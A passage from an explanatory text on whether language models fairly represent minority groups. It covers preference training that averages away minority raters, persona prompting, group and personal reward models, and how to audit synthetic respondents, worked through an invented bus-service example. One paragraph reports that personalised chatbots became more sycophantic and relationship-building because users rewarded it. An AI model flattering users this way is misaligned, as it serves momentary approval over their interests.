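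The standard formula for fitting rewards to choices comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the rewards until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. If a share p of raters picks A, the best fit is a reward gap of

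r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero. Only the gap matters, because adding 5 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose a bus company is training a chatbot, and a user asks how to get from the bus station to the clinic. Raters choose between a map with a short caption and written directions that include the number of crossings. Sighted people make up 90 per cent of the raters and pick the map with probability 0.8. The other 10 per cent are blind and pick the map with probability 0.1, because some have a little sight. The share of all raters who pick the map is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

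Now suppose the company can't recruit blind raters and has a language model choose in their place. The simulated blind raters pick the map with probability 0.6, which raises the pooled share to 0.78.

| Whose choices the company uses | Share picking the map | Reward gap in favour of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Blind raters only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Sighted raters only | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Sighted and real blind raters | 0.73 | +0.99 |
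| Sighted and simulated blind raters | 0.78 | +1.27 |

With real blind raters, the data are accurate, but the map still gets a higher reward than the written directions. Accurate data alone therefore don't give a minority any influence over which answer wins. The written directions would score higher only if blind people made up more than about 43 per cent of the raters.

The real blind raters reduce the map's lead by 0.39 compared with sighted raters alone. The simulated ones reduce it by only 0.12, so replacing blind people with a poor simulation removes more than two-thirds of their influence. This loss matters most when the majority has only a slight preference. If sighted raters picked the map only 53 per cent of the time, real blind raters would bring its pooled share down to 48.7 per cent and the written directions would win, whereas with simulated raters the share would be 53.7 per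 cent and the map would win.

Preference training can then exaggerate the map's lead. If β is 0.1 in the earlier formula and both answers were equally likely before training, a pooled share of 0.73 becomes odds of about 21,000 to 1 in the map's favour.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fitted to pooled choices approaches this kind of average, with each group weighted by its share of the data. They also prove that the gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. To test this, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled reward model predicted 70.4 per cent of the second group's choices. When that group was outnumbered two to one, the figure fell to 48.8 per cent,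 and at ten to one it was 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. The researchers wrote both groups' tastes into the prompts, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much real groups differ.

Neuman observes that a model trained to maximise raters' pooled approval is aligned with the rating procedure, "not necessarily with justice", because a majority may approve of something that burdens a minority.

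### Whether models predict minority raters' judgements

The simulated raters in the example were badly wrong about blind people. Researchers have tested how well models predict the ratings of real people, but most of these tests compare raters by race and gender, and most use ratings of a single text rather than choices between two answers.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, an early test of whose views language models reflect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites it for the finding that models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated people better than those of other groups.

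In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, each on a five-point scale. They compared each model's probabilities for the five points with the ratings that different groups of people had given the same texts. When the prompt included no information about the rater, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters most closely. They matched men and women about equally well.

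Telling models trained to follow instructions whose judgement to predict made their predictions less accurate for several of the groups it was meant to help. Telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters. Agreement fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the model's ratings one more step away from the Black raters' ratings. Agreement fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women.

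The next table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A faithful model's ratings would shift by about as much as the group's ratings differ from the average rater's.

| Group named in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average | Change in the models' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
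| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced a difference for women that did not exist. Naming a group did make the politeness ratings more accurate, but mainly because the models had initially rated the emails as much too rude, and naming almost any group raised their ratings.

Models without instruction training got closer to every group when the prompt named that group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes the damage. Their figures are less certain for small groups because each text had only about six ratings in all. The figures still qualify Wang and colleagues' conclusion, based on models from 2023, that personas make little difference in annotation tasks.

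Describing the rater in more detail does not reliably improve agreement. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small open models every possible combination of the raters' recorded characteristics, on five tasks. The best results came from one to three characteristics or from none, and the full set generally made agreement worse. For toxicity, four of the five models did better with some combination than with no description. For politeness, four of the five did best with none, and adding race cut one model's agreement score from 0.349 to 0.252, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The gains for toxicity may be partly luck, because eight characteristics allow 255 combinations and the best of so many is likely to score well by chance.

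A model might do better if developers trained it on people's ratings instead of describing the person in a prompt. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) tested this with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. When the training data included a person's other ratings, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. For people with no ratings in the training data, neither gave a useful improvement. The demographic details had mostly helped with people whose combination of details was unusual enough to identify them in effect.

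Groups can still differ. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black raters' average offensiveness rating was about 0.2 points above the overall average on the five-point scale. A difference of that size could change which comments a company removes across millions of posts, but it is of little use for predicting how one Black person will rate one comment.

Models do not always predict minority groups worst. On opinion questions, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated Black personas came closest to real people's answers and simulated White personas were furthest from them. A developer who wants to know which users a model misjudges has to test it on the task in question.

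### Preferences that no answer expresses

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. If both replies in the bus example had relied on a map, blind raters could not have shown that they wanted directions in words, no matter how many raters the company had recruited.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in ordinary requests such as travel recommendations. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers they preferred, and compared these preferences with the answers of 21 models. They classified answers as traditional or secular, and as emphasising physical and economic security or self-expression, two contrasts taken from research on values. The models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the team drew four answers from one model, as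 a developer might before asking people to compare them, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained one that emphasised security.

The models could write such answers but rarely did so unless asked. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries.

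People with traditional values are not a marginalised group in most of these countries, and asking a model for diverse values might not produce an answer that works for someone who can't see a map. The team also balanced its raters by age, gender and ethnicity, which still leaves few raters from small groups. But the method suggests a cheap first step. Before recruiting blind raters, the bus company could ask blind people what a good answer would include, and make sure some candidate answers include it.

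### A reward model for each group

A developer can avoid averaging by fitting a separate reward model to each group's choices. In the example, the blind users' reward gap would be −2.20, and the help desk could send them directions in words.

To do this, the company must know which people are blind, both when it collects choices and when it answers questions. Some people won't want to disclose a disability to a bus company, and many people belong to more than one group. Occhipinti and colleagues sorted raters by gender (two categories), age (eight), race (three) and education (three). Combining all four characteristics would give 144 groups, but they never combined more than two because narrower groups had too few raters.

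Small groups also provide little data for training their reward models. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) builds on a result that the possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If sighted people supplied 9,000 comparisons and blind people 1,000, the blind users' rewards could be off by about three times as much. The paper's method learns a set of shared features from everyone's choices and uses each group's data to learn only the weights on those features. For instance, both blind and sighted users want directions that are correct and up to date, so only the weight on maps would have to come mainly from blind users' data. The method still assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group.

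Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from raters' choices. They start with two reward models, assign each rater to the model that better predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its assigned raters, and repeat. In their test with simulated raters, everyone was in the right group after four rounds. Raters don't have to state an identity, but the developer has to decide in advance how many groups to look for. The method groups people by similar tastes, so a blind user who likes short answers might be grouped with impatient sighted users instead of other blind people.

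This approach needs a record of which choices came from the same person. If 73 per cent of raters picked the map in a single pooled comparison, that could mean either that two groups disagreed or that everyone mildly favoured it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a more modest aim. It fits several reward models, without information about who the raters are, so that the models' disagreements reflect how raters' votes divided. The models then show that a minority view exists, but the help desk can't tell from them which users hold it.

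### Putting the worst-off group first

If a chatbot can't tell its users apart, it has to give them all the same answers. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training it to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. At each training step, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model in that group's favour.

The researchers had GPT-4 compare the resulting model's answers with those of the model they had started from. For one pair of groups, when GPT-4 judged by the second group's tastes, the new model won 60 per cent of comparisons. A model trained on pooled choices from equal numbers of both groups won 52 per cent, and one trained on pooled choices with the second group outnumbered ten to one won 45 per cent. The first group was no worse off, as the new model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons judged by its tastes, compared with 56 and 55 per cent for the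 other two models. These results are promising, but the test had only 50 questions.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a smaller experiment from the same study while varying the minority's share. The method's results for the minority came close to the majority's only once the minority's share reached about 20 per cent. Below that, the group's reward model was too inaccurate to identify what would help its members, so the method can fail the smallest of the minorities it is meant to protect.

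Finding the worst-off group is also difficult because it requires comparing rewards across groups, and the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gap between two rewards within a group. Suppose the help desk sends the map with probability q, and leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If the developer sets the reward for written directions to zero for everyone, sighted users get an average reward of 1.39q and blind users get −2.20q. Blind users are then the worst off whenever q is above zero, so the solution is never to send the map. If the developer sets the map's reward to zero instead, sighted users get −1.39(1 − q) and blind users get 2.20(1 − q). Sighted users are then the worst off whenever q is below one, so the solution is always to send the map.

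Both versions fit the raters' choices equally well, so the developer has to choose a common scale for the groups on other grounds, and that choice can determine which group the method protects. On any scale, the method will favour the group with the lowest score, which may be a marginalised group or just one that is hard to please.

### Models fitted to individuals

A developer can also fit a reward model to each person instead of each group. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so most methods combine components shared across users with a few personal weights. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), each simulated person makes 20 comparisons, which the method uses to estimate six weights on moral values such as care and loyalty.

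*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use a personal reward model. A developer could train a separate language model for each user, which takes the most resources, or keep one model and store a small add-on for each user. The simplest option is to have one shared model write several answers and use the reward model to choose among them, but this works only if at least one answer suits the user.

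This approach is attractive for marginalised users because nobody has to decide what blind people prefer. A blind woman's own choices determine her weights, even when she disagrees with most other blind people. Until she has made those choices, she gets a generic answer based on everyone else's.

The most realistic test so far, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), recruited participants from PRISM, a 2024 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. The researchers trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned a personal component for each participant. Two years after the original ratings, 530 participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained models to an ordinary one and to one that received a description of the user in its prompt, but the personal model was only slightly better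 than the one trained on pooled ratings.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooling did so well partly because people with different preferences also tend to ask about different things. A model can then learn what suits each kind of request without knowing who is asking. In the bus example, this would help a blind user who mentioned her screen reader, but not one who asked for directions in the same words as everyone else. The result is also an average over a sample that leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people, so the personal model may have mattered more for some participants than the average shows.

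Both trained models were also more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded this in short conversations, but it may not be good for them. A model fitted to what a lonely user likes in the moment may therefore represent her interests badly even if it represents her preferences well.

Other evidence on personal reward models is discouraging but hard to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's stated criteria. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94 per cent of the time in any subject area, and reward models designed for personalisation did worse. But the main test gave general-purpose models no information about the user, so it mostly measured how far personal criteria overlap with common ones.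 The personalised models had only one question per user, though some need several. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the answers, which may have helped it.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) reduce the loss of privacy by using anonymous comparisons to learn the main ways in which people's preferences differ. They then estimate a new user's preferences from the answers to a few questions. So far they have shown this for simulated control tasks, but not for language tasks.

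### Where to spend real people's answers

Developers with small budgets will probably keep using models to label some comparisons. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones, but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did. A simulation can therefore be good enough to choose the best product overall while mispredicting what particular users prefer.

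Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for the comparisons where a real answer would help most. They use three larger models to estimate where a small model's labels are likely to be wrong, and for whom. They then collect real answers one at a time, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the labels represent badly and to any group the developer has chosen to prioritise. With real answers for 20 per cent of the comparisons, the trained model achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that real answers for all of them would have brought. The "real" answers in these training experiments came from synthetic personas, so this result has not yet been demonstrated with people.

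Giving one group priority left fewer answers for the others. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas and gave no extra weight to badly represented ones, that tenth received more than a third of the budget. The accuracy of its labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-represented personas fell. The effect on the trained models was much smaller. In this test, finding incorrect labels mattered more than deciding whose to correct first. In the two collections where the team compared four settings of the priorities, changing the settings moved each measure by at most 0.13 points, while choosing comparisons by this method instead of at random gained at least 0.37.

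## How to audit a representation

An audit compares what a model produces about a group with what the group's members say. The auditor has to choose whom to ask, what to ask, how to compare the answers and how closely they must match. She should make these choices before seeing any results, because afterwards she could make them in ways that favour the verdict she hoped for.

### The use and the group

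An audit starts with the intended use of the model's answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models the profiles of real European survey respondents and compared the models' answers about AI with the respondents' own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best, but its answers on general attitudes varied much less than the real ones, with 54 per cent of their standard deviation, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. A researcher filling gaps in a survey would prefer Claude, while one studying how far people disagree would prefer GPT. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore decline to combine such results into one overall score.

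The council officer wants to decide which features of the bus service to pay for and where to put the stops. She needs to know roughly how many blind residents want each feature and whether her plan would make the service worse for some of them, but she doesn't need to predict any one resident's answer.

She also has to say who counts as blind. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against essentialising identities, which means treating an identity as a fixed nature that explains what a person thinks or needs. A definition should instead fit the use. Wang and colleagues' category of impaired vision included colour-blind people, who can mostly use a bus without help. For this audit, the group might be everyone who can't read the number on an approaching bus even with glasses. That includes many old people with failing sight who wouldn't call themselves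 blind or join an association for the blind.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, want members of affected communities to help identify the harms an auditor should look for. They admit that deciding who counts as affected is a legal, social and moral judgement. The officer can't avoid that judgement, but she can record who made it and who objected.

### The reference sample and the questions

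Suppose the officer postpones the decision and interviews forty blind residents. If she recruits them only through the local association, she will hear mostly from its members, so she also asks the eye clinic and the library's talking-book service to pass on invitations. She interviews people by telephone or in person, which reaches those who are offline and stops anyone from using a chatbot to answer. To test for misportrayal, she also needs a sample of sighted residents who answer as they imagine a blind resident would.

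Open questions should come before closed ones. If the officer begins by reading out the chatbot's list, residents will discuss spoken announcements and braille, and may never mention the road by the clinic. Residents should also write some of the questions, because a questionnaire written only by sighted people can leave out the same things a chatbot's list does.

A model may have seen the answers to questions from a published survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen respondents whose combined answers would be equally accurate on average. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only as accurate as 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. Memorised results are a likely reason for the difference.

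Asking a model whether it remembers a survey doesn't reliably show whether it does. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), models declined all 180 requests to recall a named survey's figures. When the prompt no longer let them decline, two models gave estimates closer to the real figures than their ordinary estimates, by 0.5 and 1.6 points on average. These models may have partly remembered the survey's table, though they were not reciting it. Questions about an unpublished bus plan avoid this problem.

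### Measures for different failures

| Possible failure | What to compare | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats outsiders' accounts | Its answers with members' own answers and with non-members' imitations | Distance to each set, in wording and in meaning |
| The answers are too uniform | Variation among the model's answers and among members' | Standard deviation, or the chance that two answers match |
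| The proportions are wrong | The share giving each answer | Total variation distance |
| The combinations are unrealistic | Each person's complete set of answers | Respondent coverage gap |
| A stated identity distorts the reply | Replies to prompts that differ only in the identity | Difference in how often something appears or goes missing |

Averages are a poor substitute for these measures because they can hide disagreement within a group. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men all chose the middle point or the one below it. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle point, and one found it very offensive.

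Greater variety isn't always an improvement. In D'Ecclesiis and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast's answers on general attitudes varied a third more than people's, but the model's average was clearly too low, so some of the extra variety was probably error.

A model can match the real proportions of answers to every question and still combine answers in ways that no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* introduces the respondent coverage gap to detect this. This measure treats a person's complete set of answers as a point and finds the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic one. It then takes the distance that only 5 per cent of real people exceed and divides it by the same figure for distances between real people. A result of 1 means the synthetic people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would.

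On 100 questions from the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude method that drew each answer separately from the real proportions, ignoring how answers go together, did better, at 1.16. It had an advantage because the models did not use the real proportions. Still, a buyer of synthetic respondents presumably expects them to resemble people more closely than unconnected random draws do.

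A counterfactual audit changes only the stated identity in a prompt. It needs no reference sample, so it takes the least work of the checks in the table. Suppose the officer sends the council's help desk 50 complaints about the late 8.15, each in two versions, one opening with "I'm blind" and the other with "I'm a teacher". If 30 of the replies to blind passengers ignore the delay and only 2 of the replies to teachers do, the help desk is often responding to the stated identity instead of the complaint. But the audit doesn't show which differences are justified. A blind passenger who asks for directions should get a different answer from a sighted one, yet the audit would find no difference if the help desk sent both the same map.

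### Setting the pass mark first

The results of a simulation depend heavily on its settings. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness, the personal details in the prompt and the number of questions asked at once. Settings that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. Cummins then reran part of a published study with 66 different settings. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who chose the settings after seeing the results could have reported either failure or success.

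An auditor should write down the model, prompt, questions, measures and pass mark in advance. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) for the 2026 survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They built a simulated respondent from each of 1,271 people's answers to the 2025 survey and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions. They registered the predictions and tests in July 2026, before anyone had answered those questions, so the model could not have memorised the results.

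They aimed to rank the questions, for example by how much Black and White residents' answers would differ. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column gives the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents, which is roughly the best any prediction could do.

| Questions ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
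|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model passed four of the six tests, failing those on variance and political differences. To count as a pass, Bafna and colleagues required only a correlation that chance would rarely produce, which is reasonable for choosing among draft questions but too weak for describing a group. The model passed the test on race, for example, but got the direction of a racial difference wrong on a question about how long people had kept their windows open. It predicted that Black residents' answers would be 0.41 standard deviations lower than White residents',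 but they were slightly higher. A council using that prediction alone to plan for heatwaves would have been misled.

### Noise, baselines and fresh data

Even a perfect model would not match a small sample exactly, because another sample of the same size would have given somewhat different answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate the total variation distance that a perfect model would show as

½ × √(2 ÷ (πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

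where n is the number of respondents and pᵢ is the share of the group who give answer i. If four answers are equally popular, this noise floor is about 0.15 for 20 respondents and 0.07 for 100.

An auditor who ignores the noise floor, the distance that sampling error alone would produce, may mistake the effect of a small sample for model error. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's uncorrected figures, models appeared to do worst on rare combinations of identities, such as Republican atheists. The average distance for that profile was 0.277, but 0.099 of it was noise. The remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for a typical profile.

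Similarity scores need a baseline for a related reason. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared a model's error when given two identities with its error when given only one of them. The error for the better-matching single identity had a median cosine similarity of 0.96 with the error for both. But the error for an unrelated identity, picked at random, scored 0.84, because the model made some of the same errors whatever identity it was given. With that shared error removed, the random baseline fell to 0.28.

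These scores compared errors in survey answers, so 0.84 can't be used to set a baseline for comparing texts. Texts still need a baseline, because any two answers about buses will share words such as "stop" and "driver". The officer should therefore also compare the synthetic blind residents' answers with sighted residents' answers about their own journeys. If the synthetic answers are as similar to these as they are to real blind residents' answers, the similarity shows only that all the answers are about buses.

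Finally, the auditor should confirm her results on data that were not used to choose the prompt or the measures. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had not registered their analysis in advance, but they recalculated their main results separately for the odd and even survey waves and got nearly the same figures. The two halves contained different questions, but 84 per cent of the people in the smaller half were also in the other. The check shows that the results hold for new questions, but it is much weaker evidence that they hold for new people. Bafna and colleagues used a stronger design, because they tested the model on answers given after they had made their choices.

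### Why small groups are hard to audit

If a share p of n randomly chosen respondents gives an answer, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If half of 30 blind residents surveyed want a stop at the clinic, the margin of error is 18 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. Comparisons within the group are even less precise. With 15 guide-dog users and 15 cane users, the margin on the difference between them is about 36 points.

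This makes it dangerous to use the common rule that a model passes if its answers don't differ significantly from the residents'. A smaller sample makes the test easier to pass, and with 30 respondents a model could be wrong by 15 points and usually pass. The officer should instead ask whether her data rule out an error too large to accept. If she can accept an error of 10 points, 30 interviews can show that a model is too inaccurate, but they can't confirm that it is accurate enough when opinion is evenly divided.

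Small samples can also miss a need. If 5 per cent of blind residents have a particular need, a random sample of 30 blind residents has a 21 per cent chance of including none of them. If only 2 per cent have the need, perhaps because they speak only Bengali, the chance is 55 per cent.

The margin of error shrinks when a sample includes much of the whole group, which is easier to achieve in a small town. If the town has only 120 blind residents, interviewing 30 of them gives a margin of about 16 points, and interviewing 90 gives about 5. A council could reach 90 people with effort, but it would not be possible to interview three-quarters of a country's blind people.

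Bang and colleagues tested models on recent American polls, using twenty subgroups defined by demographic or political characteristics. Without any poll results in its prompt, the strongest model was about as accurate as a sample of 27 members of the subgroup. A reference sample of 30 is therefore only about as accurate as the model it is meant to check. The figure of 27 is also an average. On an older set of surveys, half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. The model was equivalent to a smaller sample on surveys of populations that are underrepresented online. Bang and colleagues advise keeping human samples for such groups and for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

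### Auditing the bus service

The following numbers are invented. The officer and three blind residents agree on a pass mark before anyone runs the model. On each closed question, the distance between the synthetic and real answers may exceed the noise floor by at most 0.10. The synthetic answers must also include every need that at least four of the forty residents mention. The officer then has the model answer as 100 blind residents.

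One question asks for opinions on an extra stop outside the clinic, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

| Answer | 40 residents | 100 synthetic residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.35), or 0.55. The noise floor, which allows for chance in both sets, is about 0.12, so the model needed 0.22 or less to pass and fails badly. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this failure, because they are identical.

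The eight residents who are strongly against the stop find their way by counting stops. With a sample of forty, the true share of strong objectors could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, 100 independent answers in the right proportions would include no objector only about once in 38,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the model missing them.

Another failure is in the open answers, where the busy road by the clinic comes up in 23 of the 40 real interviews but in none of the synthetic ones.

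A colleague now adds a sentence to the prompt saying that some blind people oppose new stops, and adjusts it until 20 per cent of the synthetic residents do. Their answers to the clinic question now pass, but this is weak evidence because he fitted the prompt to that question. The officer then tries a question the colleague hasn't seen, about moving the library stop. Nine of the forty real residents object, but the synthetic residents are again unanimous.

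The colleague's synthetic objectors also misrepresent the real ones. In both sets, 85 per cent of people want spoken announcements and 20 per cent oppose the clinic stop. All eight real objectors want announcements, because reliable ones would save them from having to count stops. Only 5 of the 20 synthetic objectors want them, and most complain that another stop would slow the bus down. A councillor who read the synthetic answers might offer an express service, which would not help the real objectors. Comparing respondents' complete sets of answers or letting a few of the residents hear the synthetic interviews would reveal the mismatch.

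### Letting members read the outputs

Group members can notice things that none of the measures covers, such as a tone of pity or a detail that no blind person would mention, so they need to be free to say what is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues had LGBTQ+ annotators judge whether characters were recognisably queer, which is a different question from whether the annotators found the portrayal fair.

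Residents will also disagree with each other. Suppose ten residents hear a synthetic resident say that she never lets blindness hold her back. Four find it patronising, three like it and three don't mind. A majority vote would record no problem. The officer should report that four of ten objected, give their reasons, and check whether the objectors have something in common, such as having been blind from birth.

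A community can also run the audit itself, as Flint's residents did when they tested their tap water. Auditing a chatbot requires less equipment, but the association for the blind would need the council's exact prompt and settings. Ideally, it would also control the residents' answers. It could then publish a failure that the council would prefer not to disclose. Táíwò's warning applies here too, since the members with time to run an audit may be those the bus service already suits.

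### Models as judges

Reading thousands of outputs takes a long time, so researchers often have another language model do it. This works best when the task is narrow. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models that describe pictures, and used two other models to check pairs of descriptions for added stereotypes or unsupported interpretations. Both models' judgements closely matched those of trained human annotators. According to the paper, high agreement is expected on this kind of task, because it only involves comparing two texts and finding specific passages.

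People disagree about whether a portrayal is offensive or demeaning, for reasons connected with their lives. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide disagreement that matters. Most of the instruction-trained models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study also leaned towards White and college-educated raters, and matched the youngest raters best when the prompt gave no identity. An auditor who relies on such a model lets it speak for the group about whether the first model represented the group properly.

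Adding a second judge model helps only a little. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), an audit of how models respond to users with conditions such as autism, used two judges and treated results below a preset level of agreement as exploratory. This helps guard against erratic scoring, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. In Bang and colleagues' tests of survey prediction, the two strongest models' answers were almost three times closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. A better check is to have members of the group label some of the outputs and measure how often the judge agrees with them, with separate figures for subgroups such as guide-dog users and people with low vision.

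### What a successful audit leaves open

A model that passes an audit on one set of questions may fail on another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise researchers who show that a model reproduces known results and then trust it where no human data exist. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested predictions about new scenarios. They also report that in one large replication project, a model's success rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Good results on ordinary topics are therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the topics where marginalised groups most need it.

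A model with high average accuracy can still misrepresent a group, because its errors can correlate with identity. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but when researchers used them in a standard analysis, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a model slightly overstates how much one group wants something and slightly understates how much another does, the errors may cancel out in the overall average but still distort the difference between the groups.

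Some people may be missing from both the model's training data and the reference sample. Suppose 30 per cent of the town's blind residents are offline, and 60 per cent of them want to get bus times by telephone, compared with 10 per cent of those who are online. The true figure for all blind residents is 25 per cent, but a reference sample recruited online would put it at 10 per cent, and a model trained on web text might do the same. The audit would then find no error. The officer's telephone interviews reduce this risk, but they won't reach people no organisation knows about or reveal what residents would rather not tell the council.

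The council also shouldn't skip consulting the residents just because the model represents them accurately. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that models can sometimes estimate a group's overall views better than human annotators, but it still accepts that many high-stakes decisions require the affected communities to take part directly.

### Measuring effects on people

Alcoff's four questions concern a speaker's impulse to speak, her location, her accountability and the effects of her words. An auditor can ask the officer to write down why she used a chatbot instead of telephoning the association, although the impulse itself can't be measured. Location can be partly measured, as Occhipinti and colleagues did when they tested whose judgements the models resembled. To assess accountability, an auditor can count how many complaints residents made and how many changed the plan. These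 counts wouldn't show whether anyone at the council had tried to understand the complaints it rejected.

In Alcoff's account, the effects of speaking for others matter most. These effects can be measured, but the studies of misportrayal, flattening and misattributed distress examined only the text. In the experiment where a chatbot relayed junior colleagues' objections, researchers also asked the juniors how it had made them feel.

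Chien and Danks argue that definitions of representational harm usually describe outputs or behaviour and leave out what happens in people's minds. Researchers often assume that people who see a negative description will come to believe it, when they may well reject it. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some possible effects, such as the Talbieh Brief Distress Inventory for stress and the Perceived Cohesion Scale for a sense of belonging. Chien and Danks present a plan but report no results from using it. They warn that surveying people after every conversation would annoy them and bias their answers, and that scales need adjusting for different cultures and periods.

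The council could measure some effects more simply. It could give half the councillors the chatbot's list and the other half a summary of the forty interviews, then compare which features each group would fund before the two groups discuss the choice. A year after the new service starts, the council could ask blind residents how often they take the bus, which journeys they have given up, and whether they would answer its next consultation.

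## Correcting the output with prompts, data and statistics

A developer or official whose model fails an audit will usually try rewording the prompt first, because it takes almost no effort. Giving the model real information about the group takes more effort, especially if somebody has to collect it.

### Names in place of labels

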